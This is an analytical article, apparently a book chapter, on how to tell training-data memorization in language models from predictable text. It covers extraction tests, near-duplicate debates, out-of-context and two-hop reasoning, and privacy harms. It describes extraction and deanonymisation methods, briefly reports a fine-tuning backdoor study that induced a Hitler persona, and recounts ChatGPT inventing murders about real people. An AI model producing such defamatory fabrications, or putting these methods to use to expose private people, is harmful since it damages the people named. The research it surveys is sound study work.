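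In 2026, Cooper and colleagues objected to how Liu and colleagues had classified such texts. They argue that a near-duplicate is in effect a member of the training data, because the model has seen the content despite small differences in tokens or formatting. In their view, completing a passage from the US Constitution after the exact copies are removed is ordinary memorization of the remaining near-duplicates, and no reason to distrust extraction as evidence of memorization.

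This objection explains most of the deletion experiment's results. Removing the near-copies stopped most of the completions, as expected if near-copies cause them.

Cooper and colleagues also write that Liu and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates from the sequences they treated as non-members, which is true of exact deletion but not of the stricter rules. In one experiment, Cooper and colleagues count a 50-token continuation as near-verbatim if it is within five edits of the original. Five edits leave at least 45 matching tokens in no more than six runs, so at least one run has eight or more tokens. The 5-token rule therefore deletes every such copy, and the 1 percent of sequences that survive it are non-members even by this broader standard. But they barely weaken the objection, because most of them are alphabets and lists that a model can continue without having memorized the page.

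The fine-tuning experiment is harder for Cooper and colleagues to explain. A version with half of its tokens replaced differs from the original in about 25 of every 50 tokens, far more than the tolerance of five edits. By that standard the article is not a member of the training data, yet the models completed it, and a news article is not a predictable pattern. Their proposed definition allows a larger tolerance or another measure of similarity, but a tolerance wide enough to include these versions would also include many pages that share only a template.

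Liu and colleagues doubt that a better measure of similarity would solve the problem. They think the underlying fault is that definitions of membership consider only the text in the dataset and ignore information that enters training in other ways, such as through data preparation. Cutting an article into overlapping chunks requires having the whole article, and this preparation puts information about the article into the collection as a whole, even though each version looks mostly like noise.

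This describes the fine-tuning experiment well, where the researchers designed the data around a target. It fits the deletion experiment less well, because no one arranged the many web pages that quote the Sixth Amendment, and a search that tolerates small differences would find them. Liu and colleagues also recommend new similarity measures and suggest treating a group of similar sequences as one unit of data, so in practice their position is close to that of Cooper and colleagues.

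The two groups are also closer on the value of extraction. Cooper and colleagues present the study as an argument that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, but its published version claims only that a completed text need not be an n-gram member. An earlier draft, part of which Liu reproduces in the slides, even called completion "strong evidence" of membership, because near-duplicates or simple generalization could explain the exceptions.

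They therefore agree on most of the facts. Exact deletion leaves many completions possible, and near-duplicates are an important reason. It is still unclear how many of the remaining completions come from near-duplicates and how many from predictable patterns. Searching for neighbors of a few thousand sequences, instead of six, would give a much better estimate. It is also unclear whether ordinary web text, not designed around a target, can produce the effect of the fine-tuning experiment. Liu and colleagues found no such case in their deletion experiment.

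Whether a near-copy counts as a member of the training data is a question of definition that more experiments won't answer. The best definition depends on its purpose. If a developer trains on a pirated copy of a novel with a typing error on every page, the novelist will reasonably say that the developer trained on the book, and a definition that requires exact matches would wrongly exclude it.

A broad definition of membership can mislead in privacy cases. One of the deleted sequences that a model still completed comes from a genealogy page about the surname Newland. Such pages can be almost identical apart from the name, so a broad definition would count the Newland page as a member because of the pages about other families. Its completion could then look like leaked information about the Newlands, although the name was already in the prompt and the rest was boilerplate.

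## Telling recalled fragments from predictable language

A model can complete the Newland page without having memorized it, and the same is true of short fragments of almost any kind of text. Anyone who claims that a model built a text from memorized fragments therefore has to show that it memorized them.

Length makes a large difference because token probabilities multiply. If a model gives each token of an unfamiliar text a probability of 0.3, it will produce a particular run of 5 tokens about once in 400 attempts, a run of 10 about once in 170,000, and a run of 50 less than once in 10²⁶.

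### Comparing training passages with unseen ones

Cooper and colleagues begin with an intentionally bad test of extraction, in which they paste a passage into the prompt and ask a chatbot to repeat it. They did this with 3,000 training passages and 3,000 unseen ones, and the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B repeated both kinds equally often. Without the unseen passages for comparison, its success on the training passages might have looked like extraction.

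Serious methods can fail in the same way. With one of them, researchers search for a prompt, often a strange one, that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and they infer memorization if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues confirmed that this works on Llama 2 13B with a line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." But it also worked with a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended. Llama 2 may well have memorized the Gretzky line, but this method can't show that it did.

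Their remedy is a matched comparison, which turns an informal sanity check into a statistical test. Researchers first collect the passages they want to test, then a set of unseen passages that resemble them in source, format, length and anything else that might affect the result. They run exactly the same extraction procedure on both sets and give every passage a score, usually the probability that the model produces it. The unseen passages show how high a score can get through predictability alone. For a tested passage s and N unseen passages, the test calculates a conformal p-value:

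p̂(s) = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

Suppose there are 19 unseen passages. If s outscores all of them, p̂ is 1/20, or 0.05. If three of them score at least as high as s, p̂ is 4/20, or 0.20. If the model hadn't memorized s, the score of s would be like one more draw from the unseen group, equally likely to land at any of the 20 ranks, so it would come first only one time in 20.

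Researchers set the threshold by choosing an acceptable false-positive rate before looking at the scores. With 99 unseen passages and a rate of 5 percent, a passage must score higher than the fifth-highest-scoring unseen passage. A stricter rate needs more unseen passages. With only 19, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05.

The guarantee applies to one passage at a time, so a researcher who tests 10,000 unmemorized passages at a 5 percent rate should expect around 500 false alarms. A low score doesn't rule out memorization, since another prompt might have brought the passage out. The test also depends on the two sets being well matched. If the unseen passages are harder to predict for some unrelated reason, the threshold will be too low and the test will find memorization that isn't there.

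### Ten tokens against fifty on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the model's training data ends, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding exactly reproduced the next 10 or 50 tokens.

| Length of suffix | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the training rate |
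|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

Someone who tested only the training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54 percent to memorization. The comparison corrects the overall rate, but it doesn't identify which reproduced passages are false alarms.

The floor for 50 tokens is probably too high, because the one supposedly unseen passage that the model reproduced was not new to it. The formula turns that single passage into a floor of 2/5,001, or 0.04 percent.

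Greedy decoding shows only whether a model reproduces a suffix, so Cooper and colleagues also calculated the exact probability of each suffix when sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at every step. A 10-token suffix counted as memorized only if its probability was above 0.95, because unseen suffixes of that length often scored very high too. For a 50-token suffix, the threshold was only about 0.000009. After subtracting a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent, they could classify 2.64 percent of the 50-token suffixes as memorized but only 1.06 percent of the 10-token ones, even though the model reproduced far fewer of the 50-token suffixes.

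Short fragments can sometimes be evidence of recall. About one in a hundred of the 10-token suffixes stood out because the model was almost certain of them. But the model was given the 50 tokens that precede each suffix in the original text. If it joined the start of a novel's sentence to the end of a line from a poem, the words before the second fragment would not be the ones that preceded it in training.

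The same test could in principle cover that case, since it works with any prompts as long as both sets of passages get the same treatment. Researchers could put the novel's phrase before the poem's, measure how probable the poem's phrase becomes, and compare the result with similar pairs from unseen works. The Wikipedia experiment didn't include such pairs, so it provides no evidence that models join fragments.

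### One book at a time

A lawsuit usually concerns a particular book, which isn't a random sample, so the conformal test doesn't apply. Cooper and colleagues instead paired each of four books from the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a later book by the same author. They moved a window through both books in small steps and calculated the probability of each run of 50 tokens given the 50 tokens before it. They used the highest probability in the later book as the threshold for the earlier one. They measured coverage, the share of the earlier book's characters that fall inside at least one run above the threshold.

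The researchers first removed quotations from the later books, but only those they could trace to sources from before the end of Llama's training data. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which was paired with *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", a poem in any large model's training data. Leaving the poem in would have set the threshold by how well Llama had memorized it.

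For the 70-billion-parameter model, the thresholds ran from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. They are this small because each is a product of 50 token probabilities. A score of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average probability of about 0.38 per token, and 10⁻²⁷ to about 0.29. After cleaning, no run of 50 tokens in the later books scored above these thresholds.

By this standard, the model has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, had one run above its threshold, which is no evidence of memorization. The method can therefore give a negative result even for a book in the training data.

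These percentages have no error rate. Each threshold is the maximum from one comparison book, and a different book might have reached a higher one. Removing quotations can only lower the threshold, so a mistake there would inflate the result. The researchers rounded each threshold up to the next power of ten to be cautious. They also tried thresholds 100,000 times higher, and coverage fell only to 55.6, 46.4 and 28.4 percent, so most of the memorized text was far above the threshold.

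The cleaning also didn't extend to quotations in the earlier books, so some of the coverage may come from text that the author was quoting. Much of Coates's book first appeared as essays in *The Atlantic*, so Llama could have learned those from the magazine.

### Memorized, but too improbable to come out

A passage can be far above the threshold and still never appear in anyone's conversation. If the model produces it with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

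1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, about 3,000 attempts give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. With p = 10⁻²¹, the highest of the book thresholds, the same chance takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take almost seven times the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a narrower definition of extractable memorization. The passage must score above the matched threshold, and a fixed procedure must be very likely to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. In their example, a 95 percent chance of producing the passage within 100,000 attempts requires a p of at least about 0.00003. Much less of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable than memorized because only 12.3 percent of the book meets both conditions.

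The right number of attempts to allow depends on who is querying the model. Someone who pays for each answer may give up after a hundred, while someone with a copy of the model and a server can make millions. The definition also allows methods other than random sampling if they take a comparable amount of computation, because a systematic search through a model's most likely continuations can find some improbable passages with about as much computation as 20 samples.

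The formula helps to show why a model that reproduces a text is unlike a monkey at a typewriter, a comparison AI developers sometimes make. Both could produce any text given enough attempts, but the monkey would need vastly more. When a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* comes out within 100,000 attempts, its probability is many orders of magnitude higher than any the model assigned to comparable unseen prose.

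### Counting near-verbatim versions

An output with one wrong comma fails an exact-match test. This matters particularly for text rebuilt from altered copies. A model trained on three misquotations of Ilse Varga's sentence might divide its probability between "canal" and "river", and between "herons" and "geese". Each complete version would then be fairly improbable, even if the model almost always produced one version or another.

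In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of all continuations within a fixed number of edits of the true one. They use two measures, one that counts only token replacements as edits and another that also counts insertions and deletions.

In their example from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation of one passage with probability 0.1431. Under the standard greedy test, the model would appear unable to produce the passage at all, because a slightly different version is more likely, at 0.1477. A third version, also nearly identical, has a probability of 0.0671. Together the three come to 0.3579, so the model produces the passage or something very close to it in more than a third of attempts.

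Adding up the probabilities of every version directly is impossible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a 50-token passage in at most two positions. Sampling is simpler but slow. If the versions have a combined probability of 0.01, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Reliably estimating a combined probability around 0.001, the threshold for extraction, takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

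Their solution adapts beam search, an old method for finding probable sequences. The program extends several partial continuations at once and keeps the 20 most probable at each step. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of those that fall within the allowed number of edits. The true total is at least this sum and may be higher, because the search discards some valid versions along the way. In one test on another *Gatsby* passage, the search found about 89 percent of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, using roughly as much computation as 20 samples.

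For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the share of extractable passages rose from 1.42 percent with exact matching to 2.57 percent with inexact matching. For some passages, the probability of extraction went from zero to more than 0.85. This can happen because sampling from the 40 most likely tokens gives every other token a probability of zero. If the original contains one odd character that the model never ranks in its top 40, the model can't produce the exact text, even if it reproduces everything around that character.

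The gain also appears in books. Allowing up to five edits raised the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that Cooper and colleagues could expect to extract within 100,000 attempts from 12.3 to 18.7 percent. Without a limit on attempts, the near-verbatim share was 51.5 percent, lower than the verbatim share of 68.5 percent. The true near-verbatim share can't be lower, because every exact copy also counts as near-verbatim. The search is better at finding probable versions than very improbable ones, so it undercounts near-verbatim passages with low probabilities.

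Allowing edits also makes unseen text easier to match, so a fair comparison has to allow the same number of edits for training text and unseen text. Near-verbatim extraction still starts from one known passage, so it will catch a text that a model rebuilt with a few mistakes, but not a sentence made from two different works.

### Pooling five-word matches across a whole book

The measurements so far all concern one continuous run of text in one output. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Liu and colleagues who ran the deletion experiments, added up matches from many outputs. They studied 81 copyrighted books and three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which they had fine-tuned to turn plot summaries into prose.

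Each book was divided into excerpts, and GPT-4o summarized each excerpt in about half its length, keeping the order of the sentences. Each fine-tuned model then wrote 100 versions of every excerpt from its summary. A program marked words as covered if they were part of a run of five or more that matched any part of the book. It then unmarked runs of five or more words that also appeared in the summary. The final score is the share of the book's words still marked after pooling all the versions.

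The highest scores were between 85 and 92 percent. Models fine-tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested on other authors averaged 48.5 percent, while those fine-tuned and tested on the same author averaged 35.2 percent.

These percentages describe the pooled outputs, and no single output comes close to them. In GPT-4o's results for *The Hunger Games*, the longest covered block is 3,761 words, but the longest match in any one output is 467 words. The program formed the longer block by mapping matches from different outputs onto the book's text.

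Cooper and colleagues cite the study among work that overstates extraction, because it counts short matches without a matched comparison and its prompts may leak the wording. The study does not address this criticism directly, but it contains a good deal of evidence on both points.

The first concerns length. Liu and colleagues assigned each covered word to the longest match that contains it:

| Length of match | Tested on other authors | Tested on the same author |
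|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10 to 19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Most of the coverage therefore comes from matches well below the field's usual minimum of about 37 words. For the first group, matches of at least 50 words would cover very roughly 3 percent of an average book. In an extreme case, DeepSeek's matches cover 38.9 percent of Sally Rooney's *Normal People*, although the longest match in any single output is 18 words.

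The second objection is that a model may get the words from the summary. Suppose the summary of Ilse Varga's memoir reads: "Ilse Varga leaves the clinic on a Thursday, walks beside the canal to her home and talks to the herons." A model that has never seen the memoir could easily write "Ilse Varga walked home by the canal", which matches seven words of the original. The trimming step would remove nothing, because the summary and the memoir share no run of five words.

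Liu and colleagues checked whether summaries that resemble their excerpts more closely lead to more extraction. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, four measures of resemblance had almost no correlation with the length of the longest match. This is useful evidence that summaries don't explain the long matches. But the check looked only at the longest match for each excerpt, so it is much weaker evidence about matches of five to nine words. These short matches make up most of the coverage, and leakage from the summaries is most plausible in them.

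They also estimated how much coverage arises by chance. Two unrelated books covered each other by 0.9 percent on average. Coverage rose to 11.1 percent when they compared a book with what the fine-tuned models had written for an unrelated book. Both numbers are well below the main results, so chance overlap can't fully explain those results.

A text written for an unrelated book is a poor comparison because it has different characters, places and events, and it wasn't written from a summary of the book being tested. The proper comparison would use books published after the models' training data ended, with summaries of those books and the same 100 versions per excerpt. Any coverage would then have to come from predictable language or from the summaries.

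Another of the paper's experiments suggests that this could matter. GPT-4o fine-tuned on machine-written stories instead of real novels still covered 19.4 percent of *The Handmaid's Tale*, with no match longer than 18 words. The model may have memorized parts of the novel during its original training, so this figure isn't a clean estimate of false positives. But it is hard to describe 19.4 percent as near zero here and then treat a similar figure for another book as meaning that a fifth of it was recovered.

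The conformal test could settle much of this, using each book's coverage as its score. If a book's coverage were higher than that of all 19 comparable unseen books, the p-value would be 0.05. The main obstacle is the computation required, since a model must write 100 times the length of each book.

### The long matches

Nobody in this dispute contests the longest matches. A summary might supply the words for a seven-word match, but not several hundred words in their original order. GPT-4o's matches of 50 words or more cover 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and 43.6 percent each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. The conclusion that the model memorized a large part of these books holds even if every short match is excluded.

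When given a summary of one excerpt, the models also sometimes reproduced text from elsewhere in the book. This happened in 39.9 percent of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 21.1 percent of Gemini's and 14.3 percent of DeepSeek's. The summary in the prompt didn't describe those passages, so their wording probably didn't come from it.

The models could have learned the long matches from whole books or from excerpts scattered across the web, a distinction that bears more directly on recombination. Liu and colleagues searched two very large web collections for the 50 longest matches from each book. About 90 percent of the very longest had no exact copy in either collection. Many turned up when the search ignored case and punctuation, but roughly 13 percent of matches over 150 words were still missing.

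They argue that a model with access only to scattered excerpts shouldn't be able to reproduce hundreds of words in a row, and that some of the models probably trained on complete pirated copies. All but one of the 81 books appear in at least one of two well-known pirate collections. Training on complete copies is the simplest explanation, and probably the right one for most of the long matches, but it isn't proven. None of the three developers has disclosed its full training data, so the two web collections only approximate it, and the search would miss copies with changed or missing words. Models did recover text from such copies in the fine-tuning experiments on altered articles, though only short passages.

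More popular books also had higher coverage, with a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and its average coverage. This fits the idea that models learn from quotations, reviews and excerpts as well as from the book itself, but the full text of a popular book may also appear more times in the training data.

### Ordinary requests, plots and characters

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave popular chatbots everyday tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial, rather than prompts designed to extract training data. They then searched a large collection of web text for passages of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the answers. Up to 15 percent of the chatbots' text was in these matching passages, and in the worst cases an entire answer could be found online. Text that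 people wrote about the same things overlapped with the web far less.

Fifty characters is only about nine English words, so much of this overlap falls in the range where memory and predictability are hard to tell apart. The comparison with humans doesn't separate them either, since chatbots may match the web more often because they remember more of it or because they write more conventionally. The models are also old by now. The study of the 81 books gives a somewhat newer result. Working from summaries of a book, GPT-4o before any fine-tuning produced text that matched 7.4 percent of the book on average, with no match longer than 26 words. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts overlap with the whole web and the other with a single book.

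A model can also copy a novel's events and characters without repeating its sentences. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) measured this non-literal copying as well as literal copying. The rate of literal copying rose from 0.2 percent in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 10.5 percent in the 70-billion-parameter version, while non-literal copying rose from 2.3 to 6.9 percent. In the smaller model, copied events and characters were more common than copied text, and a search for matching words would have missed them.

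These rates also date from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models. Plots need a matched comparison at least as much as phrases do, because two thrillers about a stolen painting will share some events even if neither author has read the other. An unusual name is better evidence of recall than a chase or a betrayal, if the name wasn't in the prompt.

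## Facts about people that no training document states

Extraction tests compare a model's output with a source, which can be a sentence, a whole book or only a plot. If a model infers a fact about someone from clues in several documents, as it might with Ilse Varga's kidney disease, there may be no source to compare the output with.

Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model can see while it answers. For example, a user asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and the model immediately names Camilo José Cela. Unless its training data already connected the two people, the model has to get from Swift to 1989 and from 1989 to Cela without writing down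 the steps.

### Identifying a city from distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, introduced the form of this research closest to recombination, in which the clues are scattered over many training documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements such as "City 50337" being 16,900 km from Sydney. No document stated that City 50337 was Paris. One distance only places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second, from another known city, usually leaves two candidates, and a third identifies the right one, so the model has to combine documents. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the unknown one, since a nearby city would almost reveal the answer. They also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorized.

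The data covered five hidden cities, with about 5,000 statements for each. When the researchers asked which city a label stood for, the models named it correctly 56 percent of the time on average. The models could also use the answer without writing out intermediate steps. Given a choice between a typical food of the hidden city's country and foods from neighboring countries, they put 57 percent of the probability on the right food.

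The other four tasks used coin flips and arithmetic:

| Task | What a training document shows | What the model must work out | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Flips of a biased coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but the models' probabilities separated a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 in 22 of 24 cases |
| Functions | An input and output of a named function | The function | Correct code for most simple functions, such as x + 14, but trouble with ones that both multiply and add |
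| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is even or odd | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the correct values |

A model could pass these tests by recalling its training examples when it answers. To check, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the documents into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model they hadn't fine-tuned, and again didn't let it write out any steps. This model essentially failed on cities, coins and parity, so the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the hidden facts during training. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both.

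The conditions were very favorable because every document was about the hidden facts, and in four of the five tasks all the clues to a fact shared one label. The researchers thought that models of the time were unlikely to do this where it would be dangerous, because those situations would require more complex reasoning. Few people leave thousands of consistent clues under one name, although a prolific forum user might.

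Fewer clues can be enough if the training data already describes the person. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. No single detail identified him, but the model adopted his persona. This is fairly strong evidence that a model can identify someone from scattered details. But Hitler is one of the most written-about people in history, and training data has no comparable record of a private person.

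Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model could recognize a chatbot by its habits. They trained GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about three invented chatbots, but on no examples of their conversations. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers then showed GPT-4o samples of one chatbot's replies, as if it had written them itself, and asked for its name.

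After seeing replies in German, GPT-4o gave the name "Pangolin" at least 84 percent of the time. But it already gave that name 49 percent of the time without seeing any replies, and it failed to identify the other two chatbots. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, identified none of them. The descriptions did help in a second experiment, where the researchers gradually trained GPT-4o to use more words beginning with vowels. It reached 50 percent after four rounds, while a model that had never seen the descriptions needed seven.

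The privacy equivalent would be a model that has read about someone's writing habits and then identifies that person as the author of an anonymous post. One success in six combinations of chatbot and model is weak evidence that models can do this.

### Joining two facts from separate documents

A few specific facts are usually enough to expose a private person. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can combine two facts. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on facts about invented characters. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They would then ask the models where Russ's spouse was born.

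The researchers wrote every fact in 30 ways so that the models would learn the fact and not just one wording of it. For 450 pairs of facts, the training data also included a question that combined the two facts, along with its answer, to teach the models how to combine facts. The test used 243 other pairs, for which the models had seen only the separate facts.

The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They also answered most of the combined questions when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two open models, where the researchers could measure answer probabilities, the correct city was on average no more probable than a city taken from another question.

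One possible reason is the order of a model's computation. A model passes text through a series of layers, so it has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the early layers of Llama 3 8B on marriages and later ones on birthplaces. This didn't help, and neither did training the model to represent "Hay" internally before it answered.

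Their best guess is that the model learns "Hay" in two incompatible forms. From the marriage, it learns to output the name, and from the birthplace, it learns to respond to the name as an input. Writing "Hay" out turns the output into an input, which would explain why written steps work so well.

Llama 3 8B could sometimes answer immediately when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when it had learned one of them in its original training. In the last case, for example, the researchers trained it on the fact that a fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favorite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20 percent of the combined questions correctly. It recalled more than 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the old ones, so it combined them in roughly a third of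 the cases where it could have.

This fits the result for City 50337, where the model had to learn which city the label meant but had already learned what people eat in France. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry. Models reliably combine two facts if the later one in the chain stays within the training distribution (roughly, if it resembles the training data), and fail otherwise, even when they have learned both facts. As a remedy, the paper proposes a looped design, which makes the model's internal representations more alike from layer to layer. That would address much the same mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspect.

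Success on real facts is harder to interpret, because a model may have seen the answer next to the name in the question. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Many pages mention both Johansson and the United States, so a model could answer without knowing the year. They therefore excluded questions where the name and the answer might have appeared together in training. Anyone who accuses a model of inferring a secret should make the same check, since a single forgotten web page may state the secret in full.

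Size probably helps models combine memorized facts, but the models have to be very large. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, scored about 50 percent on questions where finding a birth year required first identifying another person. Most of the others scored close to chance, although all of them answered the one-step version almost perfectly. Even the largest models lost most of their advantage when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

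The best commercial models now answer many two-step questions about well-known facts immediately, though they still do much worse on questions that need more steps. Nobody has shown that they can do the same with facts about private people that appear in only one or two documents.

### Three documents about Ilse Varga

Suppose a birdwatching club's newsletter thanks "greyheron52, whose real name is Ilse Varga". A translation agency lists Ilse Varga among its staff. On a health forum, greyheron52 describes starting dialysis. No document connects Varga's name or the agency with an illness.

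If someone asks a model what illness Ilse Varga has, it probably can't answer from its weights alone. It would have to combine two obscure facts from separate documents, one linking her name to the pseudonym and the other linking the pseudonym to the dialysis. Balesni and colleagues found that models performed at chance under those conditions. The newsletter also gives the pseudonym before the name, and models that learn a relationship in one order often can't recall it in the other, which researchers call the reversal curse. Asking which of the agency's translators is ill adds another step.

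A model is more likely to infer an unstated fact about a subject its training data covers well. If greyheron52 has posted for years about tram lines, floods and local bakeries, the model might infer which city the posts come from even if none of them names it. If Varga worked for a famous company, the model might be able to identify who runs it, which would hardly harm her.

Writing out the steps removes most of the difficulty of combining the facts. A model that has memorized the newsletter and the forum post can first write down Varga's pseudonym and then what greyheron52 said about dialysis. Many chatbots now reason in text before they answer, so Varga gets little protection from models' failure to combine the facts without written steps. A user can also combine the facts by asking who greyheron52 is and then what illness greyheron52 has.

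But the model still has to have memorized both facts. Balesni and colleagues repeated each fact in 30 phrasings, whereas a model may retain almost nothing from a forum post that occurs once in a huge collection. If the model has no search tools, its poor memory of rare documents, rather than an inability to reason, is probably Varga's best protection.

Search tools remove that protection too. A chatbot with web access can look up her name, find the newsletter, search for the pseudonym and open the forum. All the relevant text is then in its prompt, so none of it needs to have been in the training data. Deleting the three pages from the training data would make no difference while they remained online.

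The conclusion could still be wrong, because someone else may use the name greyheron52 on the health forum. The model would then attribute a stranger's kidney disease to Varga.

### Is memorization the wrong worry?

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that privacy research concentrates on leaks from training data while more serious threats get little attention. They used GPT-4.1 to sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy, published at leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, by the kind of incident the research could help with:

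| Kind of incident | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A model repeats its training data | 48.4% |
| A provider exposes users' chats, through a breach or through its own policies | 43.6% |
| A model infers a personal attribute from a text or photo | 5.8% |
| An AI agent leaks information it is working with | 2.0% |
| A search tool gathers scattered public facts about someone | 0.2% |

The last row amounts to two or three papers. Mireshghallah and Li give an example in which ChatGPT's deep research tool found the name of someone's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code, which matters because people use pets' names as answers to security questions. Their example of inference is a trend from April 2025, when users uploaded photos of dim bars and ordinary street corners and ChatGPT often worked out where the photos were taken. The model doesn't need to have memorized anything about the victim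 in either case. Differential privacy wouldn't prevent such inferences, because it limits what training reveals about one record, not what a model can conclude from general knowledge.

The count is good evidence of where researchers have put their effort, but the small percentages are imprecise. A check of 50 papers found the sorting 96 percent accurate, and the 4 percent error rate is larger than either of the two smallest shares. The percentages also depend on how the categories are defined. Mireshghallah and Li put work on "attribute inference attacks" in the first row, with training data, although some of it may be relevant to the third.

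Mireshghallah and Li's claim that the most pressing harms lie outside memorization is harder to establish, because counting papers doesn't measure how many people each kind of incident hurts. Their evidence on that point is mostly individual incidents. They also say the threat of verbatim repetition of pretraining data is overstated, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times, but counts of exact copies leave out near-duplicates. They accept that memorization during fine-tuning is a real risk.

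For someone like Varga, though, the experiments support their priorities. A search tool can connect her three documents far more easily than a model can from its weights alone.

### The complaint over Arve Hjalmar Holmen

A model can also combine true details about a real person with invented ones. The best-documented case concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure. In March 2025, noyb, a Vienna nonprofit that brings data protection cases, filed a complaint against OpenAI on his behalf (noyb, 2025).

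According to the complaint, Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, whose bodies were found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It also said he had tried to kill a third son and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Nobody has accused Holmen of a crime, but he does come from Trondheim and have three sons, and noyb describes the age difference in the story as "eerily similar" to the real one.

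It isn't clear whether the model had memorized something about Holmen or guessed the true details. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so a story about an invented Norwegian could easily take place there. Asking the same model the same question about many made-up Norwegian names, and counting how often the answer included Trondheim and three sons, would help distinguish the two explanations. Without that comparison, the case shows that ChatGPT produced a harmful mixture of true and false statements, but not that it recombined fragments of training data about Holmen.

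In a case reported in heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, ChatGPT said that a journalist who had long worked as a court reporter had committed the crimes he covered. His name presumably appeared alongside those crimes in many articles, so the model had learned a real association but got his role wrong.

In both cases the true parts make the false ones more believable. A reader who knows that Holmen lives in Trondheim with three sons has some reason to trust the rest of the answer.

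### Accuracy without a source

The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which also applies in Norway. The article requires personal data to be accurate, and the organization responsible must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

This duty doesn't depend on where a statement came from. A false claim about an identifiable person is still personal data, since otherwise a right to have false data corrected would make little sense. If OpenAI is responsible for what ChatGPT produces about Holmen, it can't defend itself by showing that no training document called him a murderer. The lack of a source would usually help the developer in a copyright case, but here it mainly makes the problem harder to fix, because there is no document to correct or delete.

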